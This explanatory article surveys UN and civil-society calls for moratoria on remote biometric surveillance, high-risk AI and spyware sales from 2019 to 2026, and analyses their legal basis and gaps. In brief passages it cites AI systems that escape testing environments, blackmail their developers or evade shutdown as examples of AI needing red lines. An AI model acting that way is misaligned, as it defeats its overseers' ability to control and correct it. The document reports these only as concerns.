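# Calls for International Moratoria on AI Mass Surveillance and Remote Biometric Tracking

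## What the calls ask for and what authority they have

Calls for international moratoria on AI surveillance are requests that governments stop selling or using certain technologies for watching people, at least until protections exist. Officials and independent experts at the United Nations have made such requests since 2019, first about the private surveillance industry and its spyware, and later about cameras that recognise faces in public places and about high-risk AI in general. A separate group of campaigners and researchers works on catastrophic risk, meaning very large or irreversible harm, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of freedom. They have mostly asked for limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Could a demand to halt AI mass surveillance unite the two groups?

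Türk (2026), the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, raised both concerns in *HRC63*, his opening statement to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026. He shared industry insiders' worry that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity, and asked the countries that host AI to agree on red lines. His examples of AI that is "too powerful" were systems that escape their testing environment or blackmail their developers. Later, in a passage on protest and free expression, he described digital surveillance as an increasingly powerful tool of repression in Angola, Myanmar and Serbia, but he did not connect it to his earlier concern or propose a red line on it.

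Three weeks later a coalition of rights groups came closer to joining them. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* reports the call, and Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) carries the text. The signatories, who work on digital rights, labour, racial justice and other issues, named the existential threat and the acceleration of surveillance in consecutive sentences, but they asked governments to halt frontier AI, not surveillance. Jason Pielemeier, who directs the Global Network Initiative, a group that works on free expression and privacy in the technology industry, compared four recent open letters on AI governance in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (2026). The title is a fair description of the problem, since the letters share concerns but take different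 approaches.

### How the technologies work

Face recognition software measures a face in an image, turns the measurements into numbers and compares them with those on file. The same steps work for a voice, an iris or a way of walking. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) stressed in *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021) that the comparison yields only a probability that two records belong to the same person. Whoever runs the system chooses the score above which it reports a match, and lowering that threshold reduces missed matches but increases false ones.

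The UN calls concern remote biometric identification, which means picking people out of a crowd at a distance. A camera captures everyone who walks past, and software compares each face with every entry in a database. This is called one-to-many matching, and it doesn't require people's cooperation or knowledge. The calls don't concern phone locks, which use one-to-one matching to compare the face an owner deliberately presents with a single stored face. Campaigners count remote biometric identification as mass surveillance (monitoring a population or crowd without individual suspicion) because the system has to scan everybody, even if the watchlist holds only ten names.

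Large-scale use can also dramatically increase the harm from seemingly small error rates, as OHCHR points out. In a hypothetical city, 100,000 people pass the cameras in a day, and ten of them are on the watchlist. If the software identifies nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand other passers-by, police receive about 109 alerts, of which nine are correct.

Police can run the matching live and stop someone on the spot, or run it later on stored footage. Retrospective searches don't allow an immediate arrest, but they let an official find out who attended a march three months earlier, even if nobody there was on any list at the time. Some products also claim to read emotions or intentions from a face. OHCHR found no solid scientific basis for that, since expressions vary between cultures and researchers have found only a weak association between expressions and emotions.

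Cameras are one of several sources of tracking data. A camera record holds a face, a place and a time, and a phone's location history holds a device number with a list of places and times. If the same device was beside the camera on four mornings when the same face went by, software has probably found the phone's owner, and a card payment at the nearest kiosk supplies a name. AI makes it feasible to do for everyone in a city what a patient detective could do for one person. Data brokers already buy, merge and resell such records, largely out of public view, and OHCHR warned that combining sources can identify people in data that had no names attached. It added that, with the right data, software can estimate how many people in a neighbourhood attend a certain place of worship, or roughly when they go to sleep.

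UN experts have since focused more on these connections than on any single device. Digital Watch's *UN experts warn of growing risks from digital surveillance and AI misuse* reports that they describe surveillance as a system in which governments, private companies and data intermediaries all take part. A UN study quoted by Computer Weekly states that "ostensibly discrete surveillance activities in fact exist across a surveillance continuum", with effects that build up over time. If that is right, a rule that covers only cameras will miss much of this surveillance.

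Spyware is software that secretly takes over a phone or computer, reads what is on it and can switch on the microphone and camera. An operator chooses a target, such as a journalist or an opposition politician, and infects that person's device. Spyware intrudes much more deeply than a street camera but usually reaches far fewer people. It is a form of targeted surveillance and need not involve AI, although UN experts have warned of AI-powered versions.

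### What each measure would stop

A hypothetical city has 5,000 street cameras and face-matching software bought from a company abroad. Police run the software live against a watchlist and keep the footage for 90 days so they can search it later.

A moratorium on remote biometric identification would stop the matching until the city or its national government met stated conditions, such as proving that the software is accurate and does not discriminate. The cameras would keep recording. The pause would be short if the conditions were easy to meet, and would amount to a ban if nobody could meet them. An actual ban would have no built-in end, so a government that wanted to resume matching would have to change the law.

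Which activities a moratorium would halt also matters. David Kaye, then the UN special rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, set off the series of calls in 2019. In the summary of his report, United Nations (2019), he asks for a moratorium on the "sale and transfer" of the private surveillance industry's tools. In his press release of 25 June, on Freedex (2019), he asks for one on their "sale, transfer and use". In the imagined city, a halt on sales would block the next purchase, but only a halt on use would turn off the software already installed.

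Under export controls, the seller's home government requires a licence before the software crosses the border and refuses one where the buyer is likely to abuse it. OHCHR wanted licences refused wherever there is a risk of buyers using the tools to violate human rights, including by targeting human rights defenders or journalists. Without a licence, our city would lose its foreign supplier, but it could turn to a domestic firm or to a company in a country with laxer rules. WorldECR's *Rapporteur calls for moratorium on spyware sales* (2019) records that Kaye thought export controls important but limited in effect, in part because the main international regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods, is not binding.

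A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that an agreement would forbid in all circumstances. If states agreed to a red line on mass surveillance, they would have to stop the live scanning of crowds in this city and every other, whoever sold the software. Whether police could still search stored footage for one named murder suspect would depend on the drafting. A red line can also concern what an AI system does by itself, such as evading shutdown, but that kind would not affect the cameras. A moratorium on frontier AI development, even a worldwide one, probably would not affect them either, because face matching does not need a frontier model. A joint campaign would have to deal with that mismatch.

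None of the measures aimed at face matching would cover the phone and payment records, so covering them would take a rule on mass surveillance itself.

### Who speaks at the UN, and with what force

The High Commissioner heads OHCHR, the UN human rights office, and speaks for it. The Secretary-General appoints the High Commissioner with the General Assembly's approval. The office investigates, reports and makes recommendations, but it cannot order a government to do anything.

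Special rapporteurs have even less power. The Human Rights Council appoints each of them to report on one subject, such as privacy or counter-terrorism. UN News' *‘Digital rights’ key to inclusive post-pandemic recovery* (2021) explains that they are not UN staff and draw no salary. That lets them say what a diplomat would not, but it also makes them easy for governments to ignore. Kaye published his call in June 2019. The Council's session ended on 12 July with a resolution on new digital technologies, submitted by Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco, South Korea and Singapore. The resolution cited several earlier reports but, according to Computer Weekly's *UN resolution ignores special rapporteur’s call for halt to spyware sales*, did not mention Kaye's.

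The Council consists of 47 states elected by the General Assembly. Its resolutions show what governments are willing to endorse, so they carry political weight that an expert's report lacks, but they are not law. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) notes in its coverage of Türk's speech that the Council cannot bind states and that the countries with the largest AI developers have no duty to heed it. The strongest wording a resolution can use is therefore to "call on" states to act. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, says a resolution on human rights defenders was the first at the UN to call on governments to ensure that nobody uses biometric recognition for mass surveillance.

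All UN member states sit in the General Assembly. Under the UN Charter, its resolutions on a subject like surveillance are recommendations too, but it can also adopt the text of a treaty and open it for signature. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. In June 2026 Lawyers' Rights Watch Canada asked in a joint statement to the Council for a binding international instrument on digital surveillance technologies. Governments would have to negotiate that instrument, in the Assembly or elsewhere.

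### The law behind the calls: article 17

One relevant treaty already exists, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the General Assembly adopted in 1966. More than 170 states are parties to it, including the United States and Russia. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. Article 17 forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence. The article does not use the words "necessary" and "proportionate", but the Human Rights Committee read them into the ban on arbitrariness in cases such as *Toonen v. Australia*. The Committee is a panel of independent experts that monitors the Covenant and is separate from the Human Rights Council. What follows applies OHCHR's account of the tests to the imagined city.

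The first requirement is legality, which means that a law must authorise the interference and specify in detail when officials may carry it out. A police chief's decision to buy software would not be enough. The law would have to set out, for example, who may be put on the watchlist and who may search the footage.

The interference must also serve a legitimate aim and be necessary for it. If the aim is to catch violent offenders, the city must show that the matching can do this and that no less intrusive method, such as ordinary detective work, would do it equally well.

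Proportionality means weighing the importance of the aim against the effect on everyone concerned, including the 99,990 people a day who are on no list. The state must also consider the cumulative effect, so it has to assess existing surveillance before adding face matching. Even a proportionate measure must not impair the essence of the right.

These tests can rule out a technology altogether. OHCHR gives the example of forcing telecommunications companies to retain everyone's communications data indiscriminately, which fails them. The tests alone do not settle whether live face matching always fails. That requires weighing the value of catching an offender against the harm of scanning a crowd, and people who accept the same tests reach different conclusions.

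Article 2 of the Covenant also requires governments to protect people from interference by companies, so a government still has a duty when a private shopping centre runs the cameras. The article refers to people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. This wording applies more clearly to the country where the cameras operate than to the country that exported the software, which may be one reason the experts ask for export rules separately.

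Enforcement is weak. The Committee can examine individuals' complaints against states that have accepted that procedure, but it cannot compel a state to comply, so enforcement depends largely on national courts and parliaments. Still, article 17 gives the calls more legal substance than the offices that issued them could. A government breaks no rule by ignoring a request for a moratorium, but if it is a party to the Covenant and its cameras fail the tests, it is in breach whether or not anyone at the UN has asked for a pause.

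### The main calls, 2019 to 2026

- June 2019: David Kaye asks for an immediate moratorium on the sale, transfer and use of surveillance technology, in his statement on Freedex.
- 2020: The High Commissioner asks for a moratorium on export licences for surveillance technology, a call that OHCHR cited the next year.
- September 2021: OHCHR asks for moratoriums on remote biometric recognition in public spaces and on the sale and use of high-risk AI.
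- September 2022: OHCHR asks for moratoriums on hacking tools and on biometric surveillance in public, as Biometric Update reported.
- March 2023: Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, special rapporteur on counter-terrorism, seeks a moratorium on certain biometric technologies, according to Biometric Update's *UN cautions against biometrics in counterterrorism campaigns*.
- June 2023: UN experts ask for strict red lines on technology that claims to recognise emotion or gender, in Global Issues' *Regulation essential to curb AI for surveillance, disinformation* (2023).
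- 2025: The UN working group on business and human rights asks for red lines on AI for remote real-time facial recognition, mass surveillance and predictive policing, in a statement on ReliefWeb.
- September 2025: Signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines ask governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026.
- April 2026: Gina Romero, special rapporteur on peaceful assembly and association, recommends prohibiting mass surveillance, indiscriminate facial recognition and highly invasive spyware, as summarised in University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN Special Rapporteur Report*.
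- Spring 2026: Several special rapporteurs jointly ask for urgent human rights safeguards on intrusive surveillance, according to JURIST's *UN rights experts concerned over increasing use of intrusive surveillance technologies*.
- June 2026: Lawyers' Rights Watch Canada asks the Human Rights Council for a binding instrument on digital surveillance technologies.
- 7 September 2026: Türk asks the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, for agreed red lines and independent verification.
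- 14 September 2026: Türk writes to states and AI developers to ask for urgent joint action on frontier models, as reported in The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026).
- 29 September 2026: Media Rights Agenda and other civil society groups ask for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI.

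## The case for a pause: the UN High Commissioner's call of 2021

In September 2021 the UN human rights office extended its demands from surveillance tools to AI in general. Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner, set them out in a report on AI and the right to privacy that the Human Rights Council had requested. The title of Computer Weekly's *UN human rights chief calls for moratorium on AI technologies* suggests a single measure, but OHCHR asked states for three:

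- a ban on AI applications that nobody can operate in compliance with international human rights law
- a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that carry a high risk for human rights, until adequate safeguards are in place
- a moratorium on the use of remote biometric recognition in public spaces, until the authorities responsible for it meet a list of conditions

### Banned uses and paused uses

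OHCHR gave two examples of AI that states should ban outright. One is government social scoring, which rates individuals on how they behave. The other is software that sorts people into groups on grounds that discrimination law prohibits, such as race or religion. Better engineering would not fix the second, because the sorting itself is discriminatory.

Live face matching is not among the banned uses. If the imagined city with 5,000 cameras bought software to label passers-by by apparent ethnicity, that software would fall under the ban, but software that compared the same faces with a watchlist of ten names would fall only under the pause. Which rule applies therefore depends on how a camera network is used, and one network can serve both uses. Emotion recognition is also missing from the banned group, which is surprising because OHCHR doubts the science and warns against police relying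 on it for stops and arrests.

The two moratoriums also differ in scope. The one on biometric recognition covers use but not sale, so a city could keep buying the software while it waited. But remote biometric recognition probably also counts as high-risk AI, in which case the other moratorium would halt sales as well. The body of the report supports this reading by giving "remote real-time facial recognition" as an example of potentially high-risk technology. Although that example mentions only real-time matching, the recommendation itself has no such limit, and on its plain wording the city would also have to stop searching its 90 days of stored footage.

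OHCHR warned at the start of the report that AI can have "negative, even catastrophic, effects". It used "catastrophic" to describe harm to human rights, and its examples are contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic and an automated grading system that disadvantaged students from public schools and poorer neighbourhoods. The report does not discuss extinction or AI systems that escape human control, which is what researchers on catastrophic risk mean by the word. Türk's later warning of "existential risks", in the open letter covered by Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), is part of a separate argument.

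### Why use should wait

The argument for a pause starts from anonymity in public. Demonstrators could once count on going unrecognised in a large crowd. Police filming weakened that protection, but officers still had to recognise people one at a time. Software can identify all or many of the participants automatically, which OHCHR called a paradigm shift in *Impact of new technologies on the promotion and protection of human rights* (2020).

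In that earlier report, on protests, the office asked for a pause on face recognition only at peaceful assemblies. In 2021 OHCHR extended the argument to public life as a whole. Remote recognition lets a state identify and track people systematically, so they can no longer go about their lives unobserved. In OHCHR's view this directly harms freedom of expression, assembly, association and movement. The harm can occur without an arrest, because someone who expects the police to know that she went to a rally may stay at home. Errors add to the harm, and the software has tended to be less accurate for women and people with dark skin.

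The evidence that surveillance deters people is mostly indirect. In 2022 OHCHR cited a survey in which a quarter of respondents who knew about Edward Snowden's disclosures of US surveillance had changed how they used some technology. In another, between 34% and 61% of writers, depending on the country, had avoided certain topics or considered doing so. Both surveys rely on self-reports and concern communications rather than cameras. They make it plausible that face recognition keeps people away from marches, but they don't measure how many people it deters.

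OHCHR held that the law should be stricter where the risk to human rights is higher, and that some uses will fail the tests of necessity and proportionality. Because identifying those uses takes time, it argued that states should keep potentially high-risk technology out of use while they assess and address the risks.

This conclusion holds only if wrongly using the technology for a few years is worse than wrongly going without it. Every new police tool takes time to assess, and nobody proposes pausing them all. Two points from OHCHR could help defend the premise. It noted that stored personal data can be used in ways nobody foresaw when they were collected, and added in 2022 that a change of government can turn surveillance built for a legitimate purpose to a different one. The city would lose some arrests by waiting if the matching proved harmless, but if it went ahead and the matching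 proved harmful, it would already hold a record of who went to which meeting, which a future government might inherit.

But some of the lost arrests might have been of violent offenders, and ending the pause would not undo the harm to their victims. OHCHR did not estimate this harm in 2021. Its 2022 review of research on video surveillance found, at most, modest reductions in some offences, such as vehicle and property crime, and generally no effect on violent crime. A comparison of many municipalities showed little or no correlation between the number of cameras and the level of crime. These findings are about cameras in general, so a police chief could fairly reply that ordinary cameras do little because nobody knows whose faces they record, and that face matching is meant to fix this.

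Both sides have little evidence about face matching itself. The High Commissioner's office first argued for a pause on its use at protests, where the case seems strongest because identification does the most political damage there. The case is weaker at airports, for example, where travellers already show their passports.

### The conditions for ending the pause

OHCHR set three conditions for resuming biometric recognition in public and adopted five others from its 2020 report. It did not say who should certify that these conditions had been met, but it named the kinds of institution that should share in overseeing AI, including data privacy authorities, sectoral regulators, anti-discrimination bodies, national human rights institutions, courts and parliaments. The possible certifiers below are inferred from that list.

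| Condition | Who could certify it | How, and what remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with privacy and data protection standards | Data privacy authority or court | Legal review of the whole programme; many data protection laws make broad exceptions for police |
| No significant accuracy issues | Independent testing laboratory | Tests with the city's own cameras and settings; OHCHR set no maximum error rate |
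| No discriminatory impacts | Anti-discrimination body | Comparison of error rates between groups, and of whom police stop |
| Human rights due diligence before and throughout deployment | Outside auditor | Review of published impact assessments; the duty continues for as long as the system runs |
| Effective, independent and impartial oversight | Parliament or court | Review of the overseer's powers, budget and appointments; states need only "consider" prior authorisation |
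| Strict laws on personal data, including facial templates | Parliament or constitutional court | Anyone can check that a law exists, but its strictness is a matter of judgement |
| Transparency about use, purchase, suppliers and accuracy, with public consultation | Data privacy authority | Inspection of published contracts and test results; suppliers may claim trade secrecy |
| Due diligence by private suppliers, with data protection and non-discrimination built into the design | Purchasing authority and its auditors | Contract terms and product audits; OHCHR asks authorities to "request" the due diligence |

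The accuracy condition looks the most technical, but it still requires a political decision. The imagined city's software wrongly flags about 100 people a day. With a false alert for only one passer-by in every hundred thousand, it would flag about one. A city council would have to decide whether either figure amounts to a "significant" problem, and whether it matters if an officer merely glances at the person or makes an arrest. (Some campaigners would object even to a system that never erred.)

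OHCHR complained in 2020 that corporate secrecy often prevents public scrutiny of face recognition products, so companies are not fully accountable for their accuracy claims. It called for further in-depth studies. In 2021 it added that states should avoid AI systems that cannot be properly audited if those systems could seriously harm human rights, and should stop intellectual property rules from blocking scrutiny.

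A moratorium on use makes some of these studies harder. If the city wants 95% confidence that the software wrongly flags fewer than one passer-by in 100,000, testers would need to see about 300,000 different people pass without a false alert. That many people would pass the cameras in three days, but the moratorium forbids scanning them. Testers could not recruit that many volunteers. They could use stored photographs instead, but they would not know how well the results apply in rain, in poor light or on the city's own cameras.

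Discriminatory impact is even harder to rule out beforehand, because it depends partly on whom the police put on the watchlist, which neighbourhoods they scan and whom officers decide to stop. Laboratory tests cannot predict those choices, though they can measure whether the software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. A government could deal with this by allowing limited, supervised trials, but OHCHR did not say whether the moratorium permits them.

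In 2020, alongside the moratorium on face recognition at assemblies, OHCHR recommended that states "never" use the technology to identify peaceful participants. Its 2021 cross-reference covered only the conditions for ending the moratorium, so it also left out this unconditional prohibition. The two documents are compatible if police who have met every condition may search a crowd for suspects in serious crimes but may not identify anyone else there. A government that read only the 2021 recommendations could miss that restriction.

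OHCHR was also inconsistent about how much proof it wanted. It recommended waiting for "adequate safeguards" for high-risk AI in general, and for the eight conditions for biometric recognition. But the body of the 2021 report says moratoriums should last until states have ensured that use of the technology "cannot violate human rights". No police tool could meet that standard if it is read literally, since an officer can violate someone's privacy with a notebook. The moratorium would then be a ban in effect, while a government eager to resume using the technology would naturally cite "adequate safeguards" instead.

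### What the call leaves open

A more basic problem with the demand to halt high-risk AI is that OHCHR did not define "high risk". It listed sectors that regulators should tackle first, including law enforcement, national security, employment, health care, education and finance. If all AI in those sectors is high-risk, the moratorium would halt software that reads X-rays or detects credit card fraud. OHCHR can hardly have intended this, because it also asked for rules that fit each sector and its risks. But a legislator could not tell from the text which systems to stop.

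The office returned to the question during negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. In an open letter reproduced by Civic Space Watch's *UNITED NATIONS*, it argued that systems with significant risks for human rights should count as high-risk, which is a nearly circular definition. It was clearer in opposing a proposal, then under negotiation, to let companies determine for themselves that their systems were not high-risk, warning that this would create legal uncertainty and undercut enforcement. The biometric moratorium largely avoids the problem of definition because it names a technology and a place, so a parliament could enact it more or less as written, unlike the other pause.

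Another objection is that the call addresses the governments that use the tools. The same government whose interior ministry wants live matching would impose the pause, judge whether the police had met the conditions, and lift it. There is a good legal reason for this, since human rights treaties bind states. OHCHR also made recommendations to companies on due diligence, diversity among developers and remedies for people their products harm, but it did not ask them to stop selling the tools.

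A country with independent courts and a strong data privacy authority might manage such a conflict of interest, but the countries with the worst abuses are less likely to. OHCHR reported in 2022 that several governments use public surveillance to identify their critics, which sometimes leads to harassment or detention. Such a government does not want to pause, and if it did announce a moratorium, it could certify its own compliance soon afterwards.

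The call also sets no end date and names no monitor. States do not have to report that they have begun a pause, and they can end it without outside approval.

### Who has to prove what

The best reply to these objections is that a conditional halt shifts the burden of proof to whoever uses the technology. Suppose the city runs live matching with no moratorium in force, and a man suspects that the software has wrongly flagged him. He has to find out that the system exists, prove that it scanned him and convince a court that this was unlawful, while the police hold the logs and the supplier holds the accuracy figures. If he fails, the matching continues. Under a moratorium, the system would stay off until the police produced the logs of a trial, the accuracy figures and the legal basis for using it.

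Human rights law already requires states to demonstrate that surveillance measures are necessary and proportionate, as OHCHR stressed in 2022, and a court applying article 17 can require them to do so. But a court does this only after somebody has discovered the surveillance and sued. The moratorium adds a duty to justify surveillance before it begins, so that those conducting it no longer benefit from secrecy and delay.

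This convincingly answers the complaint about the missing end date. A police force could wait out a three-year pause without commissioning any studies, but it has a reason to collect evidence if the pause ends only when that evidence is available.

The reply is weaker against the other objections. Someone has to classify a system as high-risk before its user has anything to prove, so the burden of proof cannot make up for the missing definition of "high-risk". Someone also has to judge whether the burden has been met. OHCHR wanted the authorities to "demonstrate" that they meet the conditions but didn't say to whom, and if their own minister decides, the burden will be easy to meet. A government that took the proposal seriously would have to add a certifier with access to the software, the power to refuse approval and no stake in the outcome. OHCHR's recommendations on independent oversight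 suggest a similar role, but they don't make the certifier's approval a condition for ending the pause.

### The office's later positions

In 2022 OHCHR repeated its call for a moratorium and widened it to cover the sale as well as the use of biometric systems, within a country and across borders. The moratorium would apply to systems that can classify people in public places as well as those that identify them, which would include software that guesses people's age or ethnicity without identifying them. It would also cover hacking tools, the subject of the special rapporteurs' separate campaign on spyware.

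OHCHR also described what use might look like after a pause. It said that authorities should use biometric recognition in public, "if used at all", only to prevent or investigate serious crimes or serious threats to public safety, and only after meeting all the human rights requirements, including the conditions of 2020 and 2021. It also wanted independent authorisation and regular independent human rights audits, and said a state would have to be able to exclude discriminatory effects.

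The passage accepts that some use could be lawful, which can be read as a concession, but it also adds a restriction. The 2021 conditions concern how a system works and who supervises it, so a city that met all eight could have used its cameras to look for people with unpaid parking fines. The 2022 text rules that out. It also describes general monitoring of people in public spaces as "almost invariably disproportionate" and says that surveillance should focus on specific places and times. Matching at one railway station for one evening, after a credible threat, might qualify, but running the software on all 5,000 cameras every day almost certainly would not, however accurate it became. The office still called its demand a moratorium, but by then the demand was close to a permanent ban on routine use.

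The office's 2026 report on AI, published on 18 June, took a different approach. The Human Rights Council had mandated it in *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote. The report covers human rights due diligence, which means identifying, preventing and reducing risks to human rights and accounting for those efforts. The UN had developed the idea mainly for companies, but OHCHR now applied it to states, at every stage from the design of an AI system to its use.

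The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* lists ten recommendations from the report, none of which is a moratorium on biometric recognition. *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, does not mention one either. The moratorium no longer seems to be among OHCHR's main demands, although neither source describes the office as withdrawing its earlier call.

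OHCHR instead recommends precaution. States that cannot effectively mitigate the risks of an AI system in areas such as law enforcement, border management, welfare or military operations should refrain from deploying it or prohibit its use altogether. In 2021, OHCHR had already advised states not to deliver public services with AI if they could not mitigate the risks. The 2026 recommendation covers far more than cameras and rests on a legal duty rather than a policy request.

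García Salamanca, in *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, a legal commentary published by the University of Valladolid, traces that duty to older international cases. They include the Trail Smelter arbitration, over fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged land in the United States, and the Corfu Channel case, over mines in Albanian waters. The principle is that a state must act on dangers it knows or ought to know about. Since researchers have documented bias and error in AI systems for years, a government can no longer claim not to know about them. García Salamanca concludes that the 2026 approach, like the moratorium, effectively makes states prove that a deployment is safe, instead of making the people affected prove harm.

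In practice the burden may be lighter than under the moratorium, because the assessment now comes before any halt. Under the 2021 call, use would stop until a system passed an assessment. Under the 2026 approach, a state assesses the system and halts its use if it finds risks that it cannot mitigate. A police force that never carries out the assessment, or carries out a lenient one, breaches its duty but keeps its cameras running.

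The newer recommendations deal better with oversight. According to CADE, they include independent audits, public registries of the AI systems that governments use, and published human rights impact assessments. Supervisory authorities would have powers to investigate and enforce in higher-risk areas. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre adds that states should remove legal barriers such as excessive trade-secret claims, which had made the 2021 accuracy condition hard to verify. All of these checks would still operate inside the state that runs the system. García Salamanca notes that OHCHR proposed no binding mechanism for states that lack the will or the technical capacity to comply, and closed by recommending that they use its advisory services.

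## The case for halting spyware sales: the UN special rapporteurs' calls

If a government refuses to limit its own surveillance but has to buy the tools abroad, the seller's government can still stop the sale. The special rapporteurs' calls on spyware emphasize this much more than OHCHR's 2021 report on AI, which relied mainly on governments to restrain their own use of the technology.

### What Kaye found

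David Kaye's report to the UN Human Rights Council, *Surveillance and human rights* (2019), deals with targeted surveillance and expressly leaves mass surveillance aside. Its main concern is governments that buy their tools from private companies. According to Privacy International, a campaign group, well over 500 companies were selling surveillance products to governments in 2016.

One of his cases concerned a US citizen born in Ethiopia who lived in Maryland and gave technical help to members of the Ethiopian diaspora. Ethiopian agents had sent an activist an infected document, which reached the man's computer and installed FinSpy, a program marketed by the German-British company Gamma Group. The program allegedly recorded his family's video calls and everything he typed, and sent the data to servers in Ethiopia. In Mexico, people reporting on corruption and the drug trade received text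 messages with links that installed Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, found Pegasus in use against people in 45 countries.

Kaye also found that vendors stay involved after a sale. Leaked documents showed that FinFisher, Gamma's spyware business, sold annual support contracts that included updates. Vendors also train customers to infect their targets' devices. Some former employees of the US National Security Agency went to work for a private company that helped the United Arab Emirates spy on political opponents.

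Almost everything the public knows about the spyware trade comes from outside researchers and journalists. After someone sent an Amnesty International employee a suspicious link, Amnesty asked Israel's defence ministry to revoke NSO's export licence. The ministry's export agency would neither confirm nor deny that the licence existed, but said NSO's licences were consistent with Israel's international obligations.

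This evidence shows that many customers abused the tools, but not what share of all use was abusive, because governments keep their lawful operations secret too. Kaye accepted that some companies might be making genuine efforts to prevent abuse, but saw no reason to take their word for it while they disclosed so little.

### What the halt would cover and how it would end

In his formal recommendation, the broadest version of his call, Kaye said states should immediately halt the export, sale, transfer, use and servicing of privately developed surveillance tools until a safeguards regime that complies with human rights is in place. He separately asked companies to voluntarily stop selling and supporting the tools.

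He said governments could resume granting export licences once there was convincing evidence either that technical limits confine a tool to lawful purposes or that it would go only to countries where an independent court must authorise its use. The second condition would allow the halt to end for one country while continuing for its neighbour, which makes it more practical than lifting the halt worldwide at once.

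Under the safeguards, the buying country's law would allow surveillance only for the most serious crimes, and a judge would have to approve each operation against a specific person. Officials would keep detailed records and tell the target afterwards, once doing so no longer endangered the investigation. By default, they could not use these tools against journalists. The public would have a say before the police bought surveillance tools, as in Oakland, California. Victims could sue, even when the government that spied on them was a foreign one.

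Companies would have to build in kill switches and systems that flag misuse, publish the main findings of regular audits, and handle complaints. A company that couldn't regularly show that it did all this would get no export licence.

Kaye also came closer than OHCHR to saying who might check. He recommended a body for surveillance companies modelled on the association that oversees private security companies. Governments, companies and civil society groups share control of that association, and its members must pass certification and audits. He also recommended a UN working group or task force to follow individual cases. Neither body would have had the power to decide when the moratorium ended.

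Some products could probably never pass the technical test. Amnesty International's *Costa Rica* (2023) proposes a permanent ban on "highly invasive" spyware, meaning software whose functions nobody can limit and whose use nobody can independently audit. Amnesty puts Pegasus in that group and calls for a temporary halt to the use of other spyware.

### Pegasus and the statement of August 2021

On 18 July 2021 Amnesty and Forbidden Stories, a non-profit journalism organisation, exposed the use of Pegasus against hundreds of journalists, human rights defenders and political leaders. NSO denied the allegations. The investigation drew on a leak of 50,000 phone numbers, according to BHRRC's *Joint open letter by civil society organizations & independent experts* (2021). The letter's signatories, 146 groups and 28 experts, asked for a halt to the sale, transfer and use of spyware.

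Eight UN experts responded on 12 August in a statement that Media Rights Agenda reproduced in *UN Human Rights Experts Call for Moratorium on Sale*. Three were special rapporteurs: Irene Khan (freedom of expression, succeeding Kaye), Mary Lawlor (human rights defenders) and Clément Nyaletsossi Voulé (peaceful assembly and association). The other five made up the UN working group on business and human rights: Surya Deva, Elżbieta Karska, Githu Muigai, Dante Pesce and Anita Ramasastry.

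They urged Israel to disclose fully how it had reviewed NSO's exports in light of its human rights obligations. They argued that NSO's denial would be credible only if the company disclosed whether it had ever conducted meaningful human rights due diligence and published the findings of any internal investigations. They also recalled Kaye's proposal of two years earlier and said the international community had "failed to heed his call".

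The eight experts called for a moratorium only on sale and transfer, whereas Kaye's proposal had also covered use and servicing. They left out use and servicing when they summarised his proposal, too. Read literally, their version would have let governments that already had Pegasus keep using it. A year later, OHCHR included use in its own call for a moratorium on hacking tools. UNOG Newsroom's *Bi-Weekly Press Briefing* quotes OHCHR spokesperson Liz Throssel as saying that authorities should hack personal devices only as a last resort.

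### How a halt on sales would work

Refusing export licences blocks new sales, but existing customers keep their software, and the exporting state has no jurisdiction over them. For this reason, "servicing" may be the most important word in Kaye's recommendation, though the 2021 statement left it out. Spyware usually enters a phone through a flaw that the manufacturer doesn't know about. Once the manufacturer fixes the flaw, the spyware can't infect updated phones until the vendor supplies another way in. A customer without support is left with a product that works on fewer and fewer devices. If exporting states required licences for updates, training and technical help, they could wind down use abroad without the customer's consent.

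The halt also wouldn't need every country's agreement. The vendors in Kaye's main examples came from Israel, Germany, Britain and Italy, so a few governments could stop much of the trade in advanced spyware. The existing export regime is poorly suited to this, however. Forty-two states took part in the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2019, and Israel was not one of them, although it said it complied. The participants added intrusion software to their control list in 2013, but they designed the arrangement to protect regional and international security, so an official could follow its rules and still approve a sale to a friendly government that spies on its critics.

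There are several ways round a halt:

- **Relocation.** A vendor can move to a country that still grants licences, or change owners and names, which also makes it harder for victims to sue.
- **Resale.** A broker in a permitted country can pass the tool on. Licences can name a single end user, but someone has to check after delivery.
- **New suppliers.** CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported a count by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace of at least 74 governments, most of them autocracies, that bought commercial spyware between 2011 and 2023. Carnegie also described a growing second tier of boutique firms and brokers.
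- **Tools that states build.** Kaye's moratorium covers only privately developed tools. A government with a capable hacking agency would lose little, and others could hire its former staff, as the Emirati case shows.

Kaye's complaint was that private companies had given advanced surveillance tools to governments that could never have developed them. A halt would achieve a good part of what he wanted if it made those governments rely on worse and more expensive products, even if some sales continued, though it looks unfair to governments that can't build their own tools.

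AI may weaken this argument. The governments behind the Pall Mall Process, a British-French initiative on the spyware trade, predicted in 2025 that AI would make intrusion tools more widely available and harder to monitor. If software can find security flaws that once only a few specialists could find, stopping sales by a few vendors will matter less.

### What governments did instead

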